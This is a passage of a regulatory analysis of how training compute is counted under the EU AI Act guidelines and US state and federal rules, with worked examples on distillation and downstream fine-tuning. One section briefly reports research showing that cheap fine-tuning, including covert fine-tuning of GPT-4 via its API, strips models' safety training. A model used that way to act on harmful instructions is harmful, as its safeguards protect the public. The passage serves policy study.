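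Compute used for evaluations and red-teaming does not count if the work is purely diagnostic, because such work does not improve the model's capabilities. If the provider later trains the model on its own answers from red-teaming, the work is no longer purely diagnostic, and the answers look more like synthetic data.

**Failed experiments and exploratory research.** Compute does not count if it improves the model only through lessons that people learn from it. This exempts, for example, research that leads to a more efficient training technique, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the provider discards. This exemption is hard to separate from the rule on discarded samples. A provider that keeps one sample in a hundred has to count the compute used to generate all of them, but if it rejects the whole batch, it may be able to call the batch a failed experiment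 and count none. A provider that generates data in many small batches might therefore report less compute than one that generates the same data in a single large batch.

When a model is distilled from a parent, or teacher, model, the compute used to train the teacher does not count toward the student's total. The Commission gives no reason. The forward passes the teacher runs to generate private training text for the student do count. Suppose the teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train, generating its outputs takes 3 × 10^24, and training the student on them takes 4 × 10^24. The student's total is 7 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to 5.7 × 10^25.

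**Reward models and other auxiliary models.** A reward model scores attempts during reinforcement learning, and a value function predicts how well an attempt will score. The compute used to train either does not count, and again the Commission gives no reason. The annex does not mention the compute used to run them, but it probably counts under the general rule because the scores determine how the main model's parameters change.

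**Recomputed activations.** The annex excludes the compute used to recalculate activations, the intermediate values that a model calculates on the way to its prediction. The backward pass needs these values, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole forward pass would add about 2 operations per parameter for each token to the usual 6, or a third more compute. The annex gives no reason for the exclusion, but one advantage is that two providers who train identical models get the same total even if one has less memory.

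The annex also does not count the compute a model uses to answer its users, even though a model can often solve harder problems if it generates more text before answering. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing compute-threshold regimes imposes duties based on this compute. The paper cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who identify four ways to reach frontier capabilities while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing components of existing models, expanding a model, and using much more compute when the model runs. The rule on reused weights limits the reuse of components and probably the expansion of models, since an expanded model usually starts from a smaller one's weights, but it has no effect on compute used when the model runs.

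### Distilled models and the "same model" rule

The exemption for teacher models is hard to reconcile with the broad view of a model's lifecycle in the same guidelines. The European Commission considers the lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run and treats any later development by the same provider as part of the same model. It took this view because techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins.

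The student with a total of 7 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold under Annex A.1. But if the same company made the teacher and the student, the student may be a later stage of the teacher, which is already a model with systemic risk. The company would then have to assess and mitigate the student's risks as part of its duties for the teacher, regardless of the student's own total.

One way to reconcile the two passages is to ask whether the student had its own large pre-training run, meaning a foundational run on a lot of data that built its general capabilities. If it did, its lifecycle began with that run, so it is a separate model and the exemption for the teacher applies. If the company made the student by removing some of the teacher's parameters and briefly training the rest, it is easier to see the student as a later stage of the teacher. The teacher's compute would also count under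 the rule on reused weights.

Many student models fall between these cases. A company may start with random weights and train them entirely on the teacher's outputs, which could count as either a pre-training run or further development of the teacher. The annex also exempts the parent's training "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". Read literally, this would let the provider of a model that learned from its own outputs leave out that model's pre-training. The Commission can't have intended this, since that compute directly updated the model's parameters. The wording more plausibly means that when a model also acts as its own teacher, the provider does not count the same training twice.

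The conflict does not arise when another company trains the student from scratch, because the "same model" rule covers only work done by the original provider or on its behalf. That company can therefore rely on the exemption more safely than the teacher's provider can. A separate rule, covered in the next section, applies to companies that modify another provider's weights.

### Two ways to estimate the total

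Providers can choose any method of estimation that is accurate enough. Annex A.2 describes two. The hardware-based approach works from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L is how long they ran, in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed they achieved on average. If the number of chips changes during training, the provider calculates each period separately and adds the results.

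The annex applies this formula to an unnamed image model with one billion parameters. Its developer reported 200,000 chip-hours, which gives N × L = 7.2 × 10^8 seconds. The Commission assumes a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50 percent:

C = (7.2 × 10^8) × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission rounds this to 10^23. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. At 45 percent, the total would be 9.7 × 10^22, just below the indicator for general-purpose models.

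The architecture-based approach counts the operations from the model's design. For large language models that use all their parameters on every token, it reduces to the formula C = 6PD from the first section. The annex applies it to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

C = 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This model is below the indicator, while another with only 600 million parameters reaches 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. Tokens count each time the model trains on them. One model in the annex trained on the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion tokens and the total is about 1.5 × 10^23. Counting each token once would give less than 10^21.

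The two methods can count the same work differently. A provider that measures utilisation from total chip activity will include the recomputation of activations, which Annex A.1 excludes. The 6PD formula leaves this out, but it also leaves out the compute used to relate each token to the others in a text, which can be large when a developer trains a model on very long documents.

Providers count every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones does not reduce the total. The guidelines do not address integer operations, which the American definitions explicitly include.

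### The 30 percent error margin

A provider's estimate must, in its best judgement, be accurate to within 30 percent of the figure it reports. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures are hard to get, especially before training is complete. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainties. When it notifies the Commission, it reports the estimate to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. With a 30 percent margin, the true total could then be from 1.6 × 10^25 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

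The 30% margin applies to the accuracy of the compute estimate and does not raise the threshold from 10^25 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider whose best estimate is 1.1 × 10^25 has to notify the Commission, even though the true total might be 7.7 × 10^24. A provider whose best estimate is 8 × 10^24 does not yet have to notify, even though the true total might be 1.04 × 10^25. It must still monitor its compute closely. The guidelines don't explain what it should do if the estimate stays just below the threshold and can't be made more precise.

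### A published calculation: the Thomson models

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, August 2026) applies the Commission's hardware-based method to models from Thomson Reuters, which provides legal and news information. The company further trained open-weight Qwen models for legal, tax and journalistic work. The table shows the calculation for the larger model, Thomson-1.0-Large. All stages used Nvidia B200 chips, with a peak speed of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second.

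| Stage | Chips | Duration | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 days | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers, in two stages | 64 | 15.7 hours | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 208 | 2.7 days | 35% | 3.8 × 10^22 |
| Grading for stage 1 | 32 | 2.7 days | 35% | 5.8 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 224 | 5.7 days | 56% | 1.4 × 10^23 |
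| Grading for stage 2 | 32 | 5.7 days | 56% | 2.0 × 10^22 |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The smaller model took 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither model is in the stricter tier. Even if the chips had run at full speed throughout, the larger model's total would have been 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 7 percent of the threshold.

The grading rows cover chips that ran other language models to score the attempts. Annex A.1 exempts only the training of such models, so the compute used to run them counts under the general rule. It adds about 6 percent to the total.

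The utilisation figures are the weakest part of the calculation. The team measured them on the smaller model and applied them to the larger one. For the first stage of reinforcement learning, the figure was 35 percent, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points, an error of nearly half. But the 30 percent margin applies to the total, which would change by about 17 percent if the reported errors for every stage went in the same direction.

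The 85 percent utilization for continued pre-training is also surprisingly high, since the Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples. Monitoring software often reports the share of time a chip is busy, which can be much higher than the share of its peak speed that it achieves. If the 85 percent measures busy time, the total is too high. The 6PD formula could have tested this, but the paper cites it as a cross-check without giving a result.

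The calculation also leaves out the training of the original Qwen model, although Annex A.1 counts the compute behind reused weights. The base model's full name, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, indicates that it uses 17 billion of its 397 billion parameters on each token. By the 6PD formula, the combined total would reach 10^25 only if the developer had trained the base model on about 94 trillion tokens. The largest number in the Commission's examples is 36 trillion. The developer may also have generated private synthetic data, and the compute used for that would count too. Thomson-1.0-Large is probably below the threshold, but Thomson Reuters can't establish this from its own records alone.

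## The EU rule for companies that modify another company's model

Thomson Reuters made its models by further training another company's model. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the provider, the person or organisation that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. According to the Act's preamble, fine-tuning can produce a new model, but the Act does not specify when the company doing the fine-tuning becomes the new model's provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, this normally happens when the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

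### The same training by two different companies

Suppose a provider trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, releases it, and later trains it with another 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the "same model" rule, the later training counts toward the original model's total, which becomes 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP. This is above the threshold for systemic risk, so the provider has to notify the Commission.

If the provider instead publishes the weights and a second company does the same extra training, the second company adds 31 percent of the original compute. That is less than a third, so it normally does not become a provider and has nothing to notify, even though the two finished models could be identical. The second company's version also has cumulative compute above 10^25, because the compute behind reused weights counts, but it is unclear who would have to treat it as a model with systemic risk. The original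 provider did not do the extra training and may not know about it.

The one-third test applies only to companies other than the original provider, as Orrick notes. An original provider that doubles its model's training compute still has the same model, and must keep one set of documents up to date and continue to assess the model's risks. Treating it as the same model stops the provider from resetting its compute total by giving an update a new name. When another company does the training, the Commission also has to decide which company should be responsible for the change.

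Anyone who trains the model on the original provider's behalf counts as the original provider. This partly addresses a concern in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning that the rules prohibit the developer from doing itself. The Commission would still have to show that the subsidiary was acting for its parent.

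### The one-third test and its fallback

A downstream modifier becomes a provider only if its modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Using more than a third of the original model's training compute is an "indicative criterion" for such a change, but the European Commission's FAQ page presents this threshold as the rule itself. The difference could matter if a modification uses little compute but makes a model much more dangerous, because the Commission could still argue that the change is significant.

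For a model with systemic risk trained on 9 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 3 × 10^25 FLOP. But many developers do not publish their training compute. If the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it, the guidelines replace it with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The modifier's limit is then a third of that threshold.

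| Original model | Limit if the modifier knows or can estimate the original compute | Limit if it can't |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 4 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| 6 × 10^23 FLOP, no systemic risk | 2 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

Some summaries don't clearly distinguish the two limits. For example, the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists the fallback figures as if they were the main test.

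The fallback limit is almost always stricter than the normal one, because a model's training compute is usually above the threshold that replaces it in the calculation. A modifier therefore rarely benefits from not knowing the original figure, and it can acquire duties because the original provider kept that figure secret. For example, adding 10^25 FLOP to the model in the first row amounts to 11 percent of the original compute, which is well below the normal limit but three times the fallback limit.

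Whether Thomson Reuters exceeded the limit with Thomson-1.0-Large can depend on whether it can estimate the original model's compute. It used about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to modify the original Qwen model. By the formula C = 6PD, with 17 billion parameters in use, that is less than a third of the original compute if Qwen's developer trained the model on more than about 13.5 trillion tokens. If Thomson Reuters can't estimate the original compute, a fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP applies, and the continued pre-training alone used more than seven times that amount (2.5 × 10^23 FLOP). The guidelines do not explain whether a rough lower bound, such as "at least 15 trillion tokens", is a good enough estimate to avoid the fallback limit.

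The original model's class also determines how the modifier counts compute. The modifier uses the cumulative count from the previous section if the original model has systemic risk, and otherwise uses the narrower count, which is limited to parameter updates.

### Why the limit is a fraction

SB 1047 set a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. The 6PD formula shows why. If D₁ is the number of tokens in the original training and D₂ the number in the modification, the modifier's share is:

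(6 × P × D₂) ÷ (6 × P × D₁) = D₂ ÷ D₁

The number of parameters cancels out, so a modifier exceeds the limit if it trains on more than roughly a third as much data as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the limit is about 5 trillion, whether the model has 10 billion parameters or 400 billion. The Commission wanted to treat models of different sizes equally and avoid discouraging companies from modifying small ones. A fixed limit low enough to matter for small models would cover fairly minor changes to large ones.

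But because the limit is a fraction of the original model's training compute, companies can add a lot of compute to the largest models without passing it. A company can add 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^25, for example. A new model trained with 2.9 × 10^25 FLOP would be at nearly three times the threshold for systemic risk. The limit also rises as original developers train on more data, even if a given amount of extra training is just as risky as before.

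The Commission gives weaker reasons for setting the limit at a third. It expects a modification of that size to change the model enough to interest authorities and companies building on it, and to involve enough data to justify copyright duties. For models with systemic risk, it also considers that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the resulting change in risk. These reasons support giving duties to companies that make large modifications, but they would support a limit of a quarter or a half about as well. The guidelines cite no experiments showing that models change significantly at around a third. The Commission accepts that few modifications may currently reach the limit and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

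### What a new provider has to do

A modifier that becomes the provider of a model without systemic risk has duties only for its own changes. It has to document the modification, have a copyright policy for the data it used, and publish a summary of that data. A company outside the EU also has to appoint a representative in the EU. The exemptions for open-source models can remove the documentation and representative duties, but not the copyright policy or the data summary.

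The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The modifier must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers. The guidelines do not limit these duties to the modification, and doing so would be difficult because a model's risks come from both the original training and the changes. Williams and colleagues warn that a modifier may not know enough about how the original developer built the model to identify its risks, or have enough access to reduce them.

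It is less clear who must document changes that fall below the limit. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) suggests that responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider, even though another company made the changes. If the original provider does not update its documentation, the new biases and risks that fine-tuning can introduce may go undocumented.

Orrick, citing the Blue Guide, the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, sees an exception when the modifier places the model on the market under its own name or trademark. The Act's definition of a provider gives this some support. But companies routinely sell fine-tuned models under their own names, so a broad exception would make many of them providers after very little training. That would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that a modifier becomes a provider "only if" the change is significant.

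### Fine-tuning through the provider's interface

Many companies fine-tune models without having the weights. They upload examples through an application programming interface (API), the original provider trains a customised version on its own computers, and the customer uses that version through the same interface. Either company could plausibly count as the modifier, since the customer chooses the data and the provider does the training.

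Under a footnote in the European Commission's guidelines, who counts as the modifier is assessed case by case, and control of the model's weights may be an important factor. In the usual arrangement, the original provider controls the weights, which suggests that it is the modifier. The customised version would then be part of the original model's lifecycle, and the one-third test would not apply to the customer. If the customer instead downloads the weights and trains them on rented chips, it controls the new weights and is the more likely modifier.

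Control is a sensible factor because the company holding the weights can monitor the model, add safeguards or withdraw it. Using this factor also means that a provider offering fine-tuning to thousands of customers may be responsible for thousands of versions, each trained on data it did not choose. The guidelines do not explain how the provider should document these versions. The provider could restrict what customers do. Williams and colleagues mention one possible rule that would require a provider to block fine-tuning above, for example, 10 percent of the original training compute, or to carry out extra checks before allowing it.

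### Small modifications that change a model's risks

Someone other than a model's developer can fine-tune it to undo its safety training, such as training to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons. The research that Williams and colleagues review shows that this can be done cheaply while leaving most of the model's abilities intact. In one study, researchers covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to act on harmful instructions. Another found that training on ordinary, harmless data sets could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards.

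Modest training can also improve a model's abilities. A study by Davidson and colleagues, summarised by Williams and colleagues, examined techniques such as teaching a model to use a search engine or having it choose between several of its own answers. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. When the techniques involved fine-tuning, it typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute, far below the one-third threshold. The gains were on particular benchmarks and do not show that the model became equivalent overall to one trained with five times the compute.

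Other methods barely involve training. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) gives knowledge editing and activation steering as examples. Knowledge editing changes particular facts stored in a model, and activation steering alters the model's intermediate calculations as it runs. Both can substantially change behaviour with negligible compute. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) says the one-third test may be useful for fine-tuning but expresses doubt that it works for methods like these.

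The best defence of the rule is that the original provider can anticipate small modifications. The Commission argues for regulating large modifications because the original provider can't reasonably foresee their effect on systemic risk, which implies that it should foresee the effect of at least some smaller ones. Developers already know that fine-tuning can remove safeguards, so a provider assessing a model with systemic risk should consider this before publishing the weights. Once the weights are public, however, the provider can't stop anyone from removing the safeguards, and the Commission may have no provider duties to enforce against whoever does. There is little evidence yet of how much harm this causes. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused a particular harm.

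### Several companies modifying a model in turn

Suppose three companies in turn modify the model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, each adding 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to the previous company's version. Each stays below the limit of 3 × 10^25, so none becomes a provider under the one-third test. Together they add 7.5 × 10^25, or 83 percent of the original compute, which would put a single company far over the limit.

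The guidelines do not address such chains, and it is unclear which model counts as the "original model" for the second and third companies. If it is always the first provider's model, the limit stays at 3 × 10^25. If it is the version each company starts from, the limit grows with every step. Three companies that each used just under a third of the compute behind their starting version would then produce a model with almost 2.4 times the original compute, since (4/3)³ ≈ 2.37. It is also unclear whether a single company has to add its own modifications together, which the US export rule on model weights also left open.

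Companies that planned such a chain together might not escape the obligations. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the Commission usually treats the coordinator or the consortium itself as the provider. The obligations would be harder to impose on independent companies that build on each other's published work.

This gap probably matters less now than the one for small modifications. At the assumed price of $1 per 10^18 operations, each step in the example costs $25 million, and few companies are likely to spend that much on a model they then give away. Chains are far cheaper for small models, but the duties companies would avoid there are mostly about documentation. The gap will matter more if companies start to spend more on modifying large open-weight models.

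### Proposed alternatives

In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose keeping a compute threshold but combining it with "consequence scanning", an assessment of whether the modification introduces new risks or amplifies existing ones. They also want the original provider and the modifier to test their versions jointly. If a problem appears in the modified version but not in the original under the same conditions, the modification is the more likely cause. They also propose a database of general-purpose models and modifications, and simpler compliance options for small companies.

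Williams and colleagues, writing before the guidelines, sketch a test that depends less on compute. A modifier could have duties only if the original model was already regulated. It would then be covered if it had knowingly altered the model's safeguards significantly, or had other reasons to believe that its changes might create unacceptable risk. One such reason could be heavy use of compute, perhaps starting at 10 percent of the threshold for regulating original models. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold, that would be 10^24 FLOP, a thirtieth of the current limit for the model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

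A modifier covered by this test would register with a regulator and show either that its changes had not made the risk unacceptable or that it had taken effective measures against the risk. The test would cover someone who removes safeguards with a few hours of fine-tuning. But it relies on modifiers to judge their own risks, and those with the worst intentions are the least likely to register. Williams and colleagues would start with voluntary guidance and duties for original developers, and regulate modifiers directly only if evidence of harm justified it.

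Regulators could also test how much a modification improves a model's abilities. This would measure their concern more directly than compute does, but they could only do it after the modification is finished.

None of these tests would solve the problem of chains by itself, because each company could still consider only its own modification. To address this, a rule could add up all modifications since the last version that had a provider and make the company that crosses the limit responsible. Each company would then need to know what the others had done. Williams and colleagues suggest borrowing from EU food law, which requires businesses to record who they bought a product from and who they sold it to. Modifiers could keep records of the model they started with and the changes they made. If those records included compute, the fallback would also be unnecessary in many cases.

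## One training project counted under each definition

The example in this section is invented. Its figures are close to the American threshold of 10^26 operations, where differences in counting matter most. If every figure were ten times larger or smaller, the American definitions would give the same result for Company A's main model.

Company A develops a general language model. In units of 10^25 operations, it spends:

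- 7.0 on pre-training;
- 1.2 on generating private synthetic data;
- 0.3 on fine-tuning;
- 2.5 on reinforcement learning, of which 1.9 goes into generating the model's attempts and 0.6 into updating its parameters;
- 0.1 on training a reward model, which scores the attempts;
- 0.2 on evaluations;
- 0.5 on failed experiments, whose results it discards.

The whole project uses 11.8 units of 10^25 operations, or 1.18 × 10^26 operations. The rest of this section uses the same unit, so the American threshold is 10.0 and the EU's is 1.0. Some of the texts also have a cost test, for which this section assumes a price of $1.20 per 10^18 operations, or $12 million per unit.

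### Company A's own total

Counting a single run gives the lowest figure. Pre-training is the largest run at 7.0, and reinforcement learning is next at 2.5. On the most natural reading of the US reporting rule proposed in 2024, A would have had nothing to report, because no run exceeds 10.0.

SB 53 adds fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original training run:

7.0 + 0.3 + 2.5 = 9.8

This total is just below the threshold. If the 1.2 used for synthetic data also counts, the total is 11.0 and A has a frontier model. The law does not settle which total is right, so it is unclear whether A has to report critical safety incidents and publish information about the model.

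A reaches the threshold if only a sixth of its synthetic-data compute, 0.2 out of 1.2, is counted. A regulator might compromise by counting only the compute behind the text that A kept. A's total would then be 10.4 if it kept half the text, but about 9.9 if it kept a tenth. A could therefore avoid the law by being more selective, even though it had used the same amount of compute and probably ended up with better data.

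The other unsettled items matter less. Adding the reward model raises the total from 9.8 to 9.9. Adding the failed experiments would raise it to 10.3, but they are hard to describe as computing for the original training run because nothing from them went into the model. Excluding the attempts generated during reinforcement learning would make a bigger difference, lowering the total to 7.9, or 9.1 with synthetic data, and leaving A below the threshold either way. However, the case for including them is stronger because reinforcement learning is named in SB 53.

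New York's amended RAISE Act uses the same definition as California's law, so it gives the same two totals. But if New York's new office adopted a rule that synthetic data counts and a California court decided that it doesn't, A would be a frontier developer only in New York.

Executive Order 14110 covered a model that "was trained using" more than 10.0, which could mean 7.0, 9.8 or 11.0.

Under the EU guidelines, A's total is also 11.0. This includes synthetic data but not the reward model's training, the evaluations or the failed experiments. The guidelines do not specifically mention attempts generated during reinforcement learning, but including them is a fairly safe interpretation. The European Commission's general rule covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the attempts are also private data that the model generates and then learns from. Leaving them out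 would give 9.1. Either way, A's model is presumed to pose systemic risk, since pre-training alone is seven times the EU threshold.

### The two cost tests

To be covered by SB 1047, a model had to exceed both 10.0 in compute and $100 million in cost. A's model costs about $118 million at 9.8, so it passes the cost test but not the compute test. At 11.0, it costs $132 million and passes both.

This assumes that the later stages count toward the cost. thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, a commentator's unofficial reading, supports this by including a developer's fine-tuning costs in the $100 million. If the bill counted only the initial run, A would be at 7.0 and $84 million, below both limits.

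The original RAISE Act, in the text from the New York State Senate, counted only the cost of the "final training run" but did not limit the number of operations in the same way, so it could count operations cumulatively and cost for a single run. If the final training run meant pre-training alone, A's model would not have been a frontier model even at 11.0, because pre-training cost $84 million. Pre-training would cost more than $100 million only if the price rose above about $1.43 per 10^18 operations.

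### What a 30 percent margin does to the result

The guidelines accept an estimate if the provider believes it is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. For A's EU total, this gives:

11.0 ± 3.3 = 7.7 to 14.3

The estimate ranges from 7.7 × 10^25 to 1.43 × 10^26 operations. The whole range is far above the EU threshold of 10^25, but it includes the American threshold of 10^26. An estimate can therefore be precise enough to apply the EU threshold but not to show whether a company is covered in California, even if everyone agrees on which operations count.

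Neither SB 53 nor the amended RAISE Act specifies an error margin or a method of estimation. If A calculated a total of 11.0, the figure would have to be accurate to within about 9 percent for A to be sure that it was over the threshold. If A calculated 9.8, an underestimate of just over 2 percent would mean that the true total was over the threshold. Errors of this size are easy to make. For example, if A calculated 11.0 from the number of chips, their running time and a utilisation of 40 percent, but the true utilisation was 36 percent, the true total would be 9.9, which is below the threshold.

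### Company B adds 2.0 to A's model

Company A now publishes its model's weights. Company B, which has no connection to A, downloads them and uses another 2.0 to train the model further.

Under the EU guidelines, B normally becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If B knows A's figure of 11.0, the limit is about 3.7. B's compute is only 18 percent of A's, so B does not become a provider. The unsettled items in A's count don't change this result, because even if A's total were only the 7.0 for pre-training, the limit would be 2.3 and B would still be below it.

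If B doesn't know A's figure and can't estimate it, the limit falls to a third of the systemic-risk threshold, or 0.33. B has used six times that amount, so it becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, even though its training is the same in both cases.

Two published numbers could be enough to spare B these duties. Suppose A discloses that its model has 500 billion parameters, all used on every token, and that it pre-trained the model on 23 trillion tokens. By the formula C = 6PD, pre-training took 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so B's limit is a third of that, or 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP. B doesn't need to know about A's synthetic data or reinforcement learning, because including them would only raise the limit.

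For SB 53, there are two open questions: whether A's synthetic data counts, and whether B has to include A's operations in its own total. The answers produce every possible combination of duties:

- If synthetic data doesn't count and B counts only its own operations, neither company is a frontier developer, although the final model took 11.8 to train.
- If synthetic data doesn't count but B includes A's operations, B is a frontier developer and A is not. B did only about a sixth of the training.
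- If synthetic data counts and B counts only its own operations, A is a frontier developer and B is not.
- If synthetic data counts and B includes A's operations, both are frontier developers, and B's total is 13.0.

The words "has used, or intends to use" in SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, favour counting only B's own 2.0.

The answer would have been clearer under SB 1047 if A's model was a covered model. B's fine-tuning compute of 2.0 is below the fixed limit of 3.0, so B would have had no duties as a developer. B's version would have been a derivative of A's model. Read literally, the derivative clause required fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, and B's cost $24 million. A would have remained responsible for taking reasonable care that derivatives did not cause critical harm.

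If A's total was 9.8, its model was not covered and the fine-tuning rule did not apply. B could then have become a developer only if both companies' operations counted toward the main threshold of 10.0.

In this example, SB 1047's fixed limit is 3.0 and the EU's limit of one third is 3.7. If B had added 3.3, it would have become a developer under SB 1047 but not a provider under the EU test. If the two regimes count the original model in the same way, the EU's main test is always more lenient than SB 1047 toward companies that modify covered models, because a covered model had to exceed 10.0, and a third of that is more than 3.0. The EU's fallback limit is stricter, at one ninth of SB 1047's limit.

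Under the original RAISE Act, B would have had no duties, because B spent $24 million and only a person who had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models was a large developer. This spending requirement made clear whose resources mattered, which SB 53 leaves open.

### Company A distils a small model

Finally, A trains a small student model from scratch on the outputs of its large model. This takes 0.5 and costs $6 million.

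Under a separate rule in the original RAISE Act, the student would have been a frontier model if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million and the large model was a frontier model above both main thresholds. The student meets the first condition. The second depends on whether synthetic data counts toward A's 10.0 and which stages count toward the cost, so the status of both models depends on the same disputes.

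The result also depends on the price of compute. At the $1 per 10^18 operations used in earlier examples, the student would cost exactly $5 million, which does not exceed the limit.

Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, the student's total is probably 0.5, a twentieth of the threshold. SB 1047 would probably not have covered the student either. At 0.5 it was too small to be a covered model, and because its weights were newly trained, it was not a copy of the large model and so not a derivative.

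The result under SB 53 changes if A makes the student by deleting some of the large model's parameters and retraining the rest with 0.5. The large model is then arguably a "preceding foundation model", so the student's total is 10.3 even without synthetic data. The student would be a frontier model, even though the larger and probably more capable model it came from is below the threshold at 9.8.

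In the EU, the student's 0.5 is 50 times the indicator for general-purpose models. Once A places the student on the market, A therefore has at least the ordinary duties for it, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. If the student counts as a separate model, it is below the systemic-risk threshold. If it counts as a later stage of the large model, A's systemic-risk duties for the large model also cover the student.

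### The results side by side

Compute figures in the table are in units of 10^25 operations. A dagger (†) marks a result or total that depends on interpretation, including the Commission's non-binding interpretation in its guidelines. "Covered" means the text would place duties on the company because of that model.

| Instrument and status | Threshold | A's large model | Company B after adding 2.0 | A's distilled model |
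|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10.0 | 7.0 or 9.8: not covered†; 11.0: covered† | 2.0: not covered†; 11.8 or 13.0: covered† | 0.5: not covered†; 10.3 or 11.5 with the large model's training: covered† |
| US reporting rule (proposed 2024) | 10.0 for a training run | 7.0: not covered† | 2.0: not covered† | 0.5: not covered |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10.0 and $100 million; 3.0 and $10 million for fine-tuning | 7.0 or 9.8: not covered†; 11.0: covered† | Not covered if A's model is covered; otherwise unclear† | Not covered† |
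| SB 53 (in force) and amended RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) | 10.0 | 9.8: not covered†; 11.0: covered† | 2.0: not covered†; 11.8 or 13.0: covered† | 0.5: not covered† |
| Original RAISE Act (replaced March 2026) | 10.0 and $100 million; $5 million for a distilled model | Covered only at 11.0, and only if the cost includes reinforcement learning† | Not covered | Covered if the large model is† |
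| EU AI Act (in force) and guidelines (not binding) | 1.0; a third of the original compute for modifiers | Covered; total of 11.0† | A's figure known: not covered†; unknown and impossible to estimate: covered† | 0.5: covered by the ordinary duties for general-purpose models†; A's systemic-risk duties for the large model may also apply† |

### Differences that come from the number

To separate the effect of the threshold from that of the counting rule, change one and keep the other fixed.

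A's large model is far above the EU's threshold of 1.0 whether its compute is counted as a single run (7.0), under SB 53 (9.8) or under the guidelines (11.0). Only the guidelines' figure exceeds the American threshold of 10.0. California uses the SB 53 figure, so A has duties for the model in the EU but none in California. California could remove this difference by lowering its threshold to 1.0 or by counting synthetic data.

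The American texts all have the same main threshold, so their disagreements about A's model come from the counting rule and the cost tests.

B's own 2.0 is twice the EU's systemic-risk threshold, so a company that trained a new general-purpose model with that much compute would be presumed to have a model with systemic risk. B avoids this presumption when A's figure is known, because the EU has a separate rule for those who modify existing models. Under SB 53, B's status depends on whether A's operations count toward B's total.

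At 0.5, the distilled model is below both main thresholds. In the EU, the ordinary duties for general-purpose models still apply to it, because the indicator for those duties is 0.01. Other duties apply only if it is linked to the larger model through the original RAISE Act's distillation rule, the EU's "same model" rule, or a count that includes the larger model's training.

A lower threshold can partly make up for a narrower count. A single-run threshold of 6.5 would cover A's 7.0. But it would also cover a company that used 6.6 for pre-training and almost nothing afterwards, whose cumulative total is far below 10.0. A threshold for one counting rule converts into a threshold for another only if developers divide their compute between stages in roughly the same way.

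### Cumulative and single-run counting

Single-run counting is easier to apply. A can calculate its figure of 7.0 without deciding whether synthetic data, attempts or failed experiments are part of training, and B can calculate its figure of 2.0 without information from A. Under cumulative counting, A's total could be from 7.9, if only parameter updates count, to 11.8, if everything does, and the American threshold lies within that range.

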